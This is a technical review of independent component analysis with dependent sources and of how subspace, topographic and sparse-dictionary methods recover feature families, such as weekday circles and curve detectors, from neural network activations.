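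p(s | u) ∝ √(det Λ) exp(−½ [Σ_i u_ii s_i² + Σ_{i<j} u_ij (s_i − s_j)²])

Here Λ is the precision matrix and the u_ij are independent and non-negative. A large u_ij makes s_i and s_j more likely to take similar values. As in topographic ICA, a lower bound makes the integral over the hidden variables tractable. The bound here replaces det Λ with the product of the u_ii.

The result is the density given earlier, with one weight for each pair of sources. A weight of zero means the two sources are independent given all the others. The algorithm alternates between computing the weights by score matching and taking a gradient step on the filters. It starts from ICA because poor local optima can create spurious correlations.

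When Sasaki and colleagues applied the model to simulated complex cells, most weights were zero. Strong links often joined parallel contours shifted slightly sideways, and some pairs of sources had strong linear and energy correlations. However, all links in the model are positive. Learning their signs too would add a discrete choice for every pair and make the problem much harder.

### Correlations that survive rescaling

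A newer approach makes no assumption about the density and puts no restriction on the dependence. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, compare several datasets, or domains, such as recordings from different people. In domain τ,

x = A D_τ s

where D_τ is a diagonal matrix that rescales each source by its own factor. The mixing matrix and the distribution of s are the same in every domain.

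Rescaling two sources doesn't change the size of their correlation, so it stays the same across domains in the right basis but generally changes in a wrong one. The earlier pair, s_1 = z_1 and s_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2, was made from two coin flips. A single dataset gives no reason to prefer this pair to the coins. If a second domain doubles s_2, the correlation between s_1 and s_2 is still 0.71, but the filters that recovered the coins in the first domain now return z_1 and z_1 + 2z_2. The correlation between these outputs has risen from 0 to 0.45, so the coins are the wrong basis.

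Xu and colleagues prove that the covariance matrices determine A up to order, sign and scale if the factors vary enough. Their condition requires at least (n+3)(n+2)(n+1)n/24 domains, which is 70 for five sources and 715 for ten. Far fewer are probably enough, since counting equations and unknowns gives a minimum of only three for any n. The sources may still have different signs in different domains, unless all the factors within each domain share a sign.

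The algorithm fits A, the factors and the covariance matrix G of the sources by making A D_τ G D_τ Aᵀ as close as possible to the observed covariance matrix of each domain. This optimization problem can have local minima. In simulations with ten correlated sources, ten domains and 5,000 samples per domain, the estimated sources had an average correlation of 0.998 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for FastICA. With 20 domains of 200 samples each, the algorithm's average correlation was 0.90. FastICA was slightly better for independent sources.

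Xu and colleagues also analysed brain scans of 565 people at rest, treating each person as a domain. Some of the five components were strongly correlated, one pair at 0.96. When they refitted the model to 20 resampled datasets, the new components correlated with the originals at 0.88 on average. The true sources are unknown, and two components correlated at 0.96 are hard to distinguish from a single component. The analysis also assumes that people differ only in the strength of each source. In simulations, moderate violations of this assumption reduced accuracy gradually.

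### Requirements and remaining ambiguity

All these methods aim to recover individual sources up to order, sign and scale, but they differ in what they require and in how much has been proved about them.

| Method | Data | Dependence between sources | Assumed density | What is proved about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Hurri | Samples in time order | Any link between levels, not estimated | None | Identifiable if K has full rank |
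| Ordinary ICA, as analysed by Kawanabe and Müller | Any order | Any link between levels, not estimated | May be wrong, within limits | A locally consistent solution, possibly with others elsewhere |
| Hirayama and Hyvärinen | Any order | Energy links, learned without loops or with symmetry | Random signs, fixed density for disturbances | No identifiability proof |
| *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* | Any order | Positive links, learned | Fixed form with learned weights | No identifiability proof |
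| Xu and colleagues | Several domains | Any, but the same in every domain | None | Identifiable if the factors vary enough |

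## Are families of features in neural networks dependent in the ways these models assume?

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a vector called an activation. Researchers often treat an activation as a sum of directions, each standing for a property of the input, such as a curved edge in an image or a day of the week in a sentence. In ICA's notation, the activation is x, the directions are the columns of A, and the features are the sources. A feature's value is zero on most inputs, because most inputs lack the property it stands for. Many features belong to families, and the members of a family are rarely independent.

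### Curves and weekdays

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a well-studied family of curve detectors. Each detector responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and more weakly as the curve turns away from it. Together, the detectors cover most orientations.

For a rough estimate of the dependence between curve detectors, suppose that 10% of image positions contain a curve, that all orientations are equally common, and that each detector is on for a quarter of the full circle of orientations. Each detector is then on 2.5% of the time. Two detectors whose preferred orientations differ by 45 degrees share half their range and have a correlation of 0.49. Two that differ by 90 degrees or more are never on together and have a correlation of −0.03. The family has the ring layout of topographic ICA, but it violates that model's assumption that all sources are uncorrelated. Correlated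 topographic analysis fits better because it allows positive correlations between neighbours.

The family of curve detectors in InceptionV1 has no fixed size. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network. These are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of the resulting features matched known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. Since orientation is continuous, a larger dictionary could probably include detectors for more orientations in between. A subspace has an advantage here because its dimension doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the orientations.

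The best-known family in language models is the features for the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by the angles between them, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group lay around a circle with the seven days in order, and those from another group did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

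To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on it, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

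With the plane found by the sparse autoencoder, the new answer also ended up ahead of the old one at layer 8 of Mistral, by an average of 2.01 on the model's logarithmic scale, compared with 2.58 for the fitted map. When the researchers varied both the angle and the distance from the centre, the day depended on the angle. However, having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly.

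### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Engels and colleagues define an irreducible feature much as Theis defines an irreducible block, but they consider only inputs on which the feature is active. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either independent or form a mixture. In a mixture, the active inputs fall into two non-overlapping groups, one of which occupies fewer dimensions. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts and dog breeds as an example of a mixture.

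The two definitions can disagree. Suppose latitude and longitude are active on the same 10% of inputs, and vary continuously and independently on those inputs. Engels and colleagues would split the pair. But over all inputs, each coordinate is zero 90% of the time. If they were independent, both would be zero only 81% of the time, but in fact both are zero 90% of the time. The same holds for any other two axes in the plane. Because the coordinates are always active together, subspace analysis keeps them in one irreducible block.

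Mutually exclusive features also end up in one block. If two features take only the values 0 and 1 and never occur together, the possible points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two independent coordinates that both vary have at least four possible points. A change of basis keeps the number of points at three, so it can't make the coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues would instead treat this pair as a mixture and split it.

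The two definitions also disagree in the other direction because they allow different changes of basis. Theis allows any invertible map, while Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. No rotation separates the two mixed uniform sources in the earlier parallelogram, so it would be irreducible under their definition, although ordinary ICA can recover both sources. Whitening the data first would remove this difference.

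Since real features satisfy such definitions only approximately, Engels and colleagues measured two quantities for two-dimensional projections of each group. The first is the smallest mutual information between perpendicular axes over all rotations, which should be high. The second is the largest share of active inputs that fit in a narrow band around some line, which should be low. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. Another way of combining the measures moved the months down to 105th. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them.

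### Why the weekdays give a plane but no axes

Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and make them equally likely. If θ is the angle of a day, the averages of cos(mθ) and sin(mθ) over the seven days are zero unless m is a multiple of 7. A product of four coordinates contains only terms with m = 0, 2 or 4, for example

cos⁴θ = (3 + 4 cos 2θ + cos 4θ)/8

so its average is the same as for a full circle. This gives

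κ_1111 = 3/8 − 3 × (1/2)² = −3/8

κ_1122 = 1/8 − (1/2)² = −1/8

These are a quarter of the earlier values, which were for a circle of radius √2. Since κ_1111 = κ_2222 = 3κ_1122 and both κ_1112 and κ_1222 are zero, every rotation of the axes within the plane fits equally well. Fourth-order methods can find the plane, but they can't find axes in it or tell seven days from a continuous ring.

The pair is also irreducible. All seven points are corners of their outline, while a grid made by two independent coordinates has only four corners. (Four seasons spaced evenly around a circle would be reducible, like the earlier four points that a 45-degree turn separates.)

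The moments of the seven points first differ from those of a full circle at order 7. The average seventh power of the points' projections onto a unit vector at angle α from Monday is cos(7α)/64, compared with zero for a full circle. This average is largest in size along the seven lines through the centre and a day. Neighbouring lines are about 25.7 degrees apart, and no two are perpendicular. So even the exact distribution determines only the directions of the days, not a pair of perpendicular axes.

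No axes make the coordinates pairwise mean independent either. For example, if the first axis points at Monday, the second coordinate is zero only on Monday, when the first is 1, so the mean of the first depends on the second. The fourth-order statistics that pairwise mean independence requires to be zero are all zero in the weekday plane, even though the condition fails.

These figures cover only inputs that mention a day. Suppose the days appear on 1% of inputs and both coordinates are zero on the rest. After rescaling to unit variance, the covariance of their energies is 49, compared with −0.5 on the circle alone. The relation κ_1111 = 3κ_1122 still holds, so there are still no preferred axes, but the dependence now looks like the effect of a very strong shared scale.

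### A ring or seven spokes?

The length of an activation's projection onto the weekday plane might indicate whether a weekday is present, and its direction might indicate which one, as in the subspaces of image filters. Engels and colleagues also found that in Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the angle measured time continuously.

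*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this reading, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but clock times moved the activation around it by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

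Uncertainty changed the length. In sentences that divided an event between two days, the activation stayed near the direction of one of them but moved towards the centre. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. So the length behaves roughly like confidence, and the direction takes seven values. (The uneven spacing of the real days might give an ICA method a preferred axis, but that axis would reflect the irregular spacing.)

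Gupta and colleagues also found that, in ordinary web text, activations for the same day were typically scattered across the plane by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. So most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together.

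In a linear mixture, other features would produce such shifts if their directions weren't perpendicular to the weekday plane. An oblique projection, like those in Cardoso's decomposition, would remove the shifts as long as the other features' subspaces don't overlap with the plane.

### Features that exclude or imply each other

Suppose features have value 1 when on and 0 when off. If two features are each on 10% of the time and never together, their covariance is 0 − 0.1² = −0.01 and each has variance 0.09, so their correlation is −0.11. If a parent feature, such as "animal", is on 20% of the time, and its child, "dog", is on in half of those cases and never otherwise, their covariance is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08, and their correlation is 0.08/√(0.16 × 0.09), or 0.67.

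Both pairs also violate pairwise mean independence. In the first pair, each feature's average drops from 0.1 to 0 when the other is on. In the second, the child's average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the parent is on. The theorem of Ribot and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to either pair.

The two pairs are in fact the same distribution in different bases. Let p and c be the values of the parent and the child, with directions a_p and a_c. Then

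a_p p + a_c c = a_p (p − c) + (a_p + a_c) c

The new features are "animal but not dog" and "dog". Each is active 10% of the time, and they never occur together. The activations don't show whether the dog direction should include the animal direction, so choosing requires another assumption, such as a preference for fewer active features.

A block in subspace analysis can hold either pair, but the block is hard to find when the features are rare. Two exclusive features that are each on 0.1% of the time have a correlation of only −0.001. Detecting that correlation at two standard errors takes about four million independent samples, even before correcting for the number of pairs tested.

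Linear correlations can also create the circles themselves. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the twelve month words form a circle when plotted on their two leading principal components. A small autoencoder trained to compress these word lists also arranged its month directions in a circle.

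The autoencoder arranged twelve artificial features, correlated in a cycle, in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them perpendicular. After whitening, such a circle no longer stands out, so ICA-based methods would have to recover it from higher-order dependence.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish these circles, whose members record the presence of words, from features that encode a numerical value. They trained a network to predict the direction of one American city from another, and it learned something close to a map. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two map dimensions of the city vectors, and to 22% when they removed those two dimensions. The two features here are coordinates, and there are as many features as dimensions. The months are twelve features in a two-dimensional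 plane, so a square mixing matrix can't represent them individually.

### Measured dependence

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, the study of ICA components in word embeddings mentioned earlier, checked whether the remaining dependence is meaningful. For closely related components, E(s_i² s_j²) was typically about 2, an energy covariance of about 1. The components for cooked dishes and beer, for example, had a value of 1.93. For unrelated components, such as dishes and historical scholars, E(s_i² s_j²) was close to 1.

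For each of 100 components, the researchers then took the component with the strongest energy correlation to it and one with a weak correlation, and asked a language model which was more related in meaning. The model chose the strongly correlated component in 69% of comparisons and the weakly correlated one in 27%. When they used the component with the fifth-strongest correlation instead of the strongest, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

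A few words can dominate these averages. The components for DNA and for acids had a value of 2.32, but for the word "ribose" the product s_i² s_j² was 3,756. Such words belong to both topics and score highly on both components. This looks more like shared meaning than a shared scale with random signs, and suggests that one component shifts the mean of the other. Energy correlation can't distinguish the two explanations, but the third-order average E(s_i² s_j) could, because it is zero for a shared scale with independent, mean-zero z_i.

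The DNA component also shows how chains form. It had strong energy correlations with components for acids (2.32), blood and organs (1.95), and evolution (1.81). Linking all pairs above 1.5 would put acids, blood and evolution in one block even if they were not directly related to each other. Enough such links could join all 300 components into one block, leaving 44,850 angles free. A network of pairwise links would describe these chains better, but no identifiability theorem covers the models that learn such networks.

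Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, used sparse autoencoders to study dependence in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked at concepts that vary along a curve or surface, such as colours, temperatures and years. Each dictionary feature usually responded to only part of a concept's range, much like a curve detector. Among the features for years, some responded to a particular last digit and others to a decade.

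They modelled which features are on together by setting b_i to 1 if feature i is on and −1 if it is off, with

p(b) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij b_i b_j + Σ_i h_i b_i)

The h_i terms account for how often each feature is on. The coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j are on together more than the other features would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that jointly span a curved set should therefore have positive couplings, and features that divide it into separate regions should have negative ones. The trained dictionaries fell between these two cases, with many overlapping and partly redundant features for each concept.

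Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of recognising families. Colours, days and temperatures separated most clearly under the couplings J_ij and under the probability that one feature is on given that another is on. Neither ordinary correlation nor the angle between dictionary directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, recovered the groups. The comparison involved only three features from each of three families, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking. But the failure of ordinary correlation fits the calculations above, in which perfect exclusion produces almost no linear correlation. A method that detects only positive energy correlations would also miss mutually exclusive members of a family.

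### More features than dimensions

So far, the theorems for dependent sources have assumed a square, invertible A. But networks probably represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and the dictionaries of Bhalla and colleagues contained 8 or 16 times as many features. In a controlled example, Prieto and colleagues found about 4,600 words represented in an autoencoder with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder, the kind ICA uses to recover its sources, could recover only 522 of them, and the rest needed a nonlinear one.

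If the sources are independent, A may still be identifiable. Wang and Seigal extend Comon's theorem to overcomplete ICA. According to their paper, A is identifiable with any number of non-Gaussian sources, as long as no two of its columns are parallel. With one Gaussian source, almost every A is identifiable for up to n(n − 1)/2 sources in n dimensions, which is about 8.4 million for n = 4,096.

But knowing A is no longer enough to recover the sources. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the first two are on, or only the third. The general reason is that a matrix with more columns than rows has no left inverse (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*).

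When sources are dependent, even the mixing matrix A can become unidentifiable. For example, with six pairwise mean independent sources and five observations, the order-4 source tensor has 96 free entries, but the observed tensor has only 70. The zeros that pairwise mean independence requires in the source tensor then rule out almost no candidates for A. A short argument shows that the same holds whenever there are more sources than observations.

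Let B be any candidate for A, and let k be a vector with Bk = 0 and no zero entries, which exists for almost every B. Suppose that some observed tensor could not come from B and a source tensor with the required zeros. Then there would be a nonzero polynomial of degree 4 in x which, after substituting x = Bs, contains only the forbidden terms c_ij s_i s_j³. This polynomial can't change when s moves along k, because x doesn't change. But its derivative along k contains the terms 3c_ij k_j s_i s_j², which nothing else cancels, so every c_ij must be zero. Hence the zeros that identify A in the square case no longer rule out any typical B. (Not every tensor belongs to a real distribution, so other constraints may remain.)

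Full mean independence leaves only 21 free entries in this example, so it might still identify A, but counting entries doesn't prove that it does. Full mean independence also doesn't hold for features that exclude or imply each other.

Blocks have a similar problem when their subspaces together have more dimensions than the activation. Engels and colleagues propose a model of this kind, a form of independent subspace analysis in which an activation is a sum of many irreducible features, each with its own small subspace. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line, and if two blocks both contribute along that line, the activation contains only the total. Forré's overview treats models with groups of dependent sources and models with more sources than observed dimensions as separate extensions of ICA, and there seems to be no general uniqueness theorem for the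 two combined.

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few features are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues use a classical condition under which a sum of k dictionary directions can't also be a sum of k or fewer others. The cosine between any two directions must be smaller in absolute value than 1/(2k − 1). The condition doesn't require independence, but it is very strict. For k = 64 the limit is 0.008, while any 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.0146 in absolute value. The guarantee therefore can't cover all combinations of 64 features, although typical combinations may still be recoverable.

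That condition also assumes the dictionary is known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses an algorithm that learns the dictionary, and finds that dependence between features matters again. The algorithm recovers all n features only if a measure of how often they occur together stays below about 1/√n, or 0.06 for the 256 features in one of the paper's simulations. Features for related concepts are the most likely to exceed this limit.

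But some dependence makes recovery easier. On the weekday circle, the directions for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday. If the days could occur in any combination, no method could tell "Monday and Wednesday" from a strong "Tuesday". But a weekday token names only one day, so two dimensions are enough to tell all seven apart.

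## What do subspace and topographic methods find in neural networks?

Several recent studies look for blocks, regions or maps in trained networks. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a network has subspaces which handle separate kinds of information, that a given method can find them, and that they are unique, so any other sound search would return the same ones. The third claim is the strongest, since a method can find useful subspaces even if many other partitions would be just as useful.

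### Bringing neighbours closer

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that a network can pack a group of mutually exclusive features into a few shared dimensions. For example, the possible previous words form such a group, because the previous word can't be both "the" and "Alice". Features from different groups often occur together and would interfere if they shared dimensions, so Huang and Hahn expect the network to give each group its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

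In one experiment, a small autoencoder compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none the rest of the time. After training, the two groups' directions were perpendicular, and each group occupied five dimensions. The separation was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time. With four groups and only ten dimensions, two of the groups shared directions. Groups therefore become perpendicular only if they are often active together and there are enough dimensions for all of them. Many features in a large language model may not meet either condition.

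Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each activation, it finds the nearest other activation within each block, then adjusts R to make these distances small on average. If a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, the points lie on a few lines and have close neighbours, but if it mixes two groups, the points spread over planes.

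Distances between neighbours also indicate entropy, which links the method to independent subspace analysis. The total correlation of the blocks is

C = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(whole activation)

A rotation doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent. Huang and Hahn treat this link as heuristic because the method adds up plain distances, while entropy depends on their logarithms. The method also skips whitening, so it can separate only subspaces that are perpendicular in the raw activations. It would leave an oblique plane and line partly mixed, as in the earlier three-dimensional example.

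The method starts by dividing GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations into 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. After some training, it estimates the mutual information between every two blocks, divides it by their combined dimension, and merges pairs above a threshold. Training then continues until no pair exceeds the threshold. Every block size is a multiple of 32, so a two-dimensional weekday plane could only appear inside a larger block. A pairwise test would also miss dependence that appears only when three or more blocks are considered together, as with the three coin flips.

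In four tests on toy networks, the method found the right blocks twice and came close in the two larger cases. Huang and Hahn attribute most of the errors to R getting stuck in a local minimum.

### Tests against known circuits

GPT-2 Small is a good test case because other researchers have traced some of its circuits, the internal parts that carry out a particular task. One circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn know from these circuits where the network has stored information that it has not yet used.

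To test whether one block of a network's activation holds a piece of information, researchers run the network on a changed sentence, copy one block into the original run, and measure how much the prediction changes. If one block holds the information, copying it should produce nearly all of the effect. For the starting year, at layer 9, copying one 64-dimensional block reduced the probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points, while copying each of the other twelve reduced it by 0.3 to 5.4 points. For the previous word, at layer 4, the largest change in the difference between the two names' scores was 3.60, and the next largest was 0.03.

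Huang and Hahn summarise five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if only one block has an effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The averages below combine raw effects, effects per dimension and effects per unit of variance.

| Partition of the activations | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
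| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, strongest in the smallest blocks | 0.38 |
| Principal components, strongest in the largest blocks | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The lead doesn't hold in every test, as the feature clusters did better on raw effects in two, which concerned the position and name of the sentence's subject at layer 8.

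Huang and Hahn chose their settings on the same five tests, which inflates the 0.71 score. But 22 of the 24 combinations they tried scored above 0.56, so the choice of settings doesn't explain the lead. Raising the merging threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 did increase the number of blocks, from 9 in every layer to between 12 and 15. Collecting the activations from a different set of texts lowered the best score to 0.61. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-2 concentrates some variables in subspaces and that the method can find them, but they don't show that the partition is unique.

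The results for layer 4 also give reason to doubt that the blocks are independent. Of the 11 blocks, four tracked the previous word, the position in the text, the topic, and whether a word had occurred before. Two had no clear meaning. The other five, which took up 512 of the 768 dimensions, all described the most recent words in slightly different ways. The estimated mutual information between blocks fell during training, but nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low in spaces with this many dimensions. Even a perfect version of this partition would leave 33,408 of the space's 294,528 rotation angles free, all of them within blocks.

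Huang and Hahn then tested two larger models on prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. For example, a prompt might contain the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize he won. At layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time.

One run replaced Planck throughout with an invented name that the model knew nothing about. Copying in one 256-dimensional block from that run made the model always follow the prompt. Copying the same block from a run that changed only the first mention, which breaks the link to the false statement, did not change the share of remembered answers. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Some blocks at layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B were similarly selective, while in the baseline partitions the two effects usually rose and fell together. Nobody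 has traced the circuits for this task, so it isn't clear exactly what information these blocks carry.

Copying part of an activation, or patching, can also mislead. Suppose activations vary along one direction that the network ignores, and never vary along a second direction to which it would respond. Patching along a diagonal between the two moves the activation in both directions, so the output changes even though the diagonal plays no part in normal processing. Huang and Hahn reply that this diagonal and the one perpendicular to it would be strongly dependent, so their method would not choose them. The reply is good if the blocks the method does choose are close to independent.

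### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations into many regions, each with its own small subspace. An activation in region k is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centre of the region, W_k holds its local directions, z is a vector of standard Gaussian variables and ε is noise. This is a mixture of factor analysers. In independent subspace analysis every block contributes to every activation, but here each activation belongs mainly to one region. As in a spherical block, the local directions matter only through the subspace they span.

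Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 such models, each to 100 million activations, using layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local dimensions per region. One narrow region was centred on the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from committees. Other regions covered a broad theme such as film genres, and a theme like emotions could extend over several regions. Of the 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

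The fitted regions became narrower as their number increased, especially in Gemma, which suggests that they are a convenient way to divide the space and not a fixed set of components. If activations came from a finite mixture of Gaussians, there would be such a set, because their distribution would determine the components up to relabelling.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the pieces affect the network's output, using a benchmark in which a method must isolate a variable, such as the continent a city is in, and change the model's answer by altering it. A supervised procedure selected the useful pieces of each unsupervised decomposition. The last column shows distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace for each variable from labelled examples.

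| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
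| Llama, position of the right answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the sparse autoencoder every time, though on the last task plain principal components beat both, scoring 74.3. A further test on Gemma suggests that the local subspaces mattered for only some variables. When the procedure could use only the centres μ_k, the scores for continent, language and country stayed at 86, 64 and 59, so single vectors were enough for these variables. But the score for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question fell from 80 to 39, so the local directions were essential there.

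The same caution applies to steering, which means pushing an activation so that the model writes about a chosen concept. The steering experiment also tested regions' centres, not their subspaces. Moving activations towards a region's centre gave a median score about twice that of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. A simple written instruction worked better than either method.

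Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of a typical reconstruction, weighted by size, came from interpretable parts, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people judged the local part of a region by comparing nearby activations with distant ones, while a language model checked the autoencoder features against existing descriptions.

### How far single directions go

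Ordinary ICA is the natural comparison because it returns single directions and ignores any grouping. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They first divided each activation by its length so that a few very long ones wouldn't dominate the fit. If all the sources share a scale σ, this division removes it, because σAz and Az point in the same direction.

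With raw activations and the usual stopping rule, FastICA converged at only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. After the division, and with a rule that accepts a layer once 95% of its components have stopped changing, 10 layers passed. Liu and Han call a component "stable" if it has stopped changing within a single run. They don't compare runs from different random starts.

They also don't test whether the components are independent. They measure kurtosis, which describes one component at a time, and find it higher for ICA components than for sparse autoencoder or random directions. Their examples suggest that dependence remains. At the word "bank" in a passage about depositing a check, the five strongest components at layer 6 of GPT-2 included ones for finance, organisations and currencies.

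The individual directions are easy to interpret, however. Expert annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 with high confidence. A second expert then wrote sentences that should or should not activate each of these 127, and found full support for 121 labels and partial support for the other six. Fifty-four of the components responded mainly to a single word, but others responded to clinical study protocols or to references back to one of two alternatives.

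Liu and Han trained classifiers that could each use only a few components. Classifiers using ICA components performed about as well as those using features from much larger sparse autoencoder dictionaries, and better than those using principal components. Deleting the few ICA components most closely tied to a topic hurt classifiers for that topic, relative to other topics, more than deleting the corresponding autoencoder features did. As more features were deleted, the autoencoders caught up and could overtake ICA.

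Single directions can also represent families. In Qwen's word embeddings, "king" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal", and "queen" also has a strong component for "Woman, Female". The family appears as a set of overlapping components and doesn't need a special plane.

ICA can find axes inside an irreducible block. If two features are never on together and each is on 1% of the time, the earlier argument puts them in one block. But each has a kurtosis of about 95, while their sum has 45 and their difference 47, so a method that looks for high kurtosis will return the separate features. This may be why Liu and Han found separate components for the letters B, U and Z. The method works only if there are enough dimensions to give each feature its own direction, and it fails for a circle.

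### Putting the axes in order afterwards

In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024) keep the directions found by ICA and change only their order. They ran FastICA on GloVe embeddings, which represent each of 400,000 words by 300 numbers. For each ICA axis, they took the 100 words that scored highest on it and averaged those words' vectors of ICA scores. They then looked for the circular order of the axes that gives the greatest total cosine similarity between the average vectors of neighbouring axes. This is a travelling salesman problem, which a standard solver can handle in about a second.

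The averages show how the top words of one axis score on every other axis. Two axes are similar if a high value of one source raises the mean of the other, or if both raise the mean of a third. Topographic ICA uses a different kind of dependence and assumes no such effect. If the z_i in its model are symmetric, all these cross-averages are zero apart from sampling noise, and Axis Tour would find no order.

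One stretch of the tour ran from axes for the Balkans and Russia through Poland, Germany and France to Canada, Australia, the English counties and football leagues. The average similarity between neighbours was 0.244, compared with 0.017 when Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the axes by skewness. That gap exaggerates the order in the data, because the tour is chosen to maximise the similarity between neighbours. By a rough calculation, the best tour of 300 random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.15. In a better check, four GPT models were shown the axes' top words and classified more neighbours as related in the tour than in the skewness order.

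The order of the axes isn't unique. Using the top 1,000 words per axis instead of the top 100 brought the axes for France and for musical instruments, previously far apart, close together. Yamagiwa and colleagues also note that a single line can't keep all related axes near each other.

They ran topographic ICA on the same embeddings, with a narrow and a wide neighbourhood. As expected from its objective, topographic ICA gave neighbouring sources higher energy correlations than Axis Tour did. With the narrow neighbourhood, the average similarity in meaning between neighbours was close to Axis Tour's, but it varied about twice as much. Related axes tended to form clusters, but meaning did not change gradually from one cluster to the next. With the wide neighbourhood, the axes showed little order in meaning, and many had obscure names or email addresses as their top words. One possible reason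 is that topographic ICA uses only the squares of the sources, while the ICA components of word embeddings are skewed, with most of their meaning on one side.

If neighbours on the tour formed natural blocks, merging them should lose little information. Yamagiwa and colleagues merged runs of neighbouring axes into single dimensions and tested the shortened embeddings on analogies, word similarity and categorisation. Axis Tour did better than topographic ICA at most embedding sizes. But merging axes in random order did slightly better than Axis Tour on analogies at 50 and 100 dimensions, so a good ordering doesn't guarantee that neighbouring axes form useful blocks.

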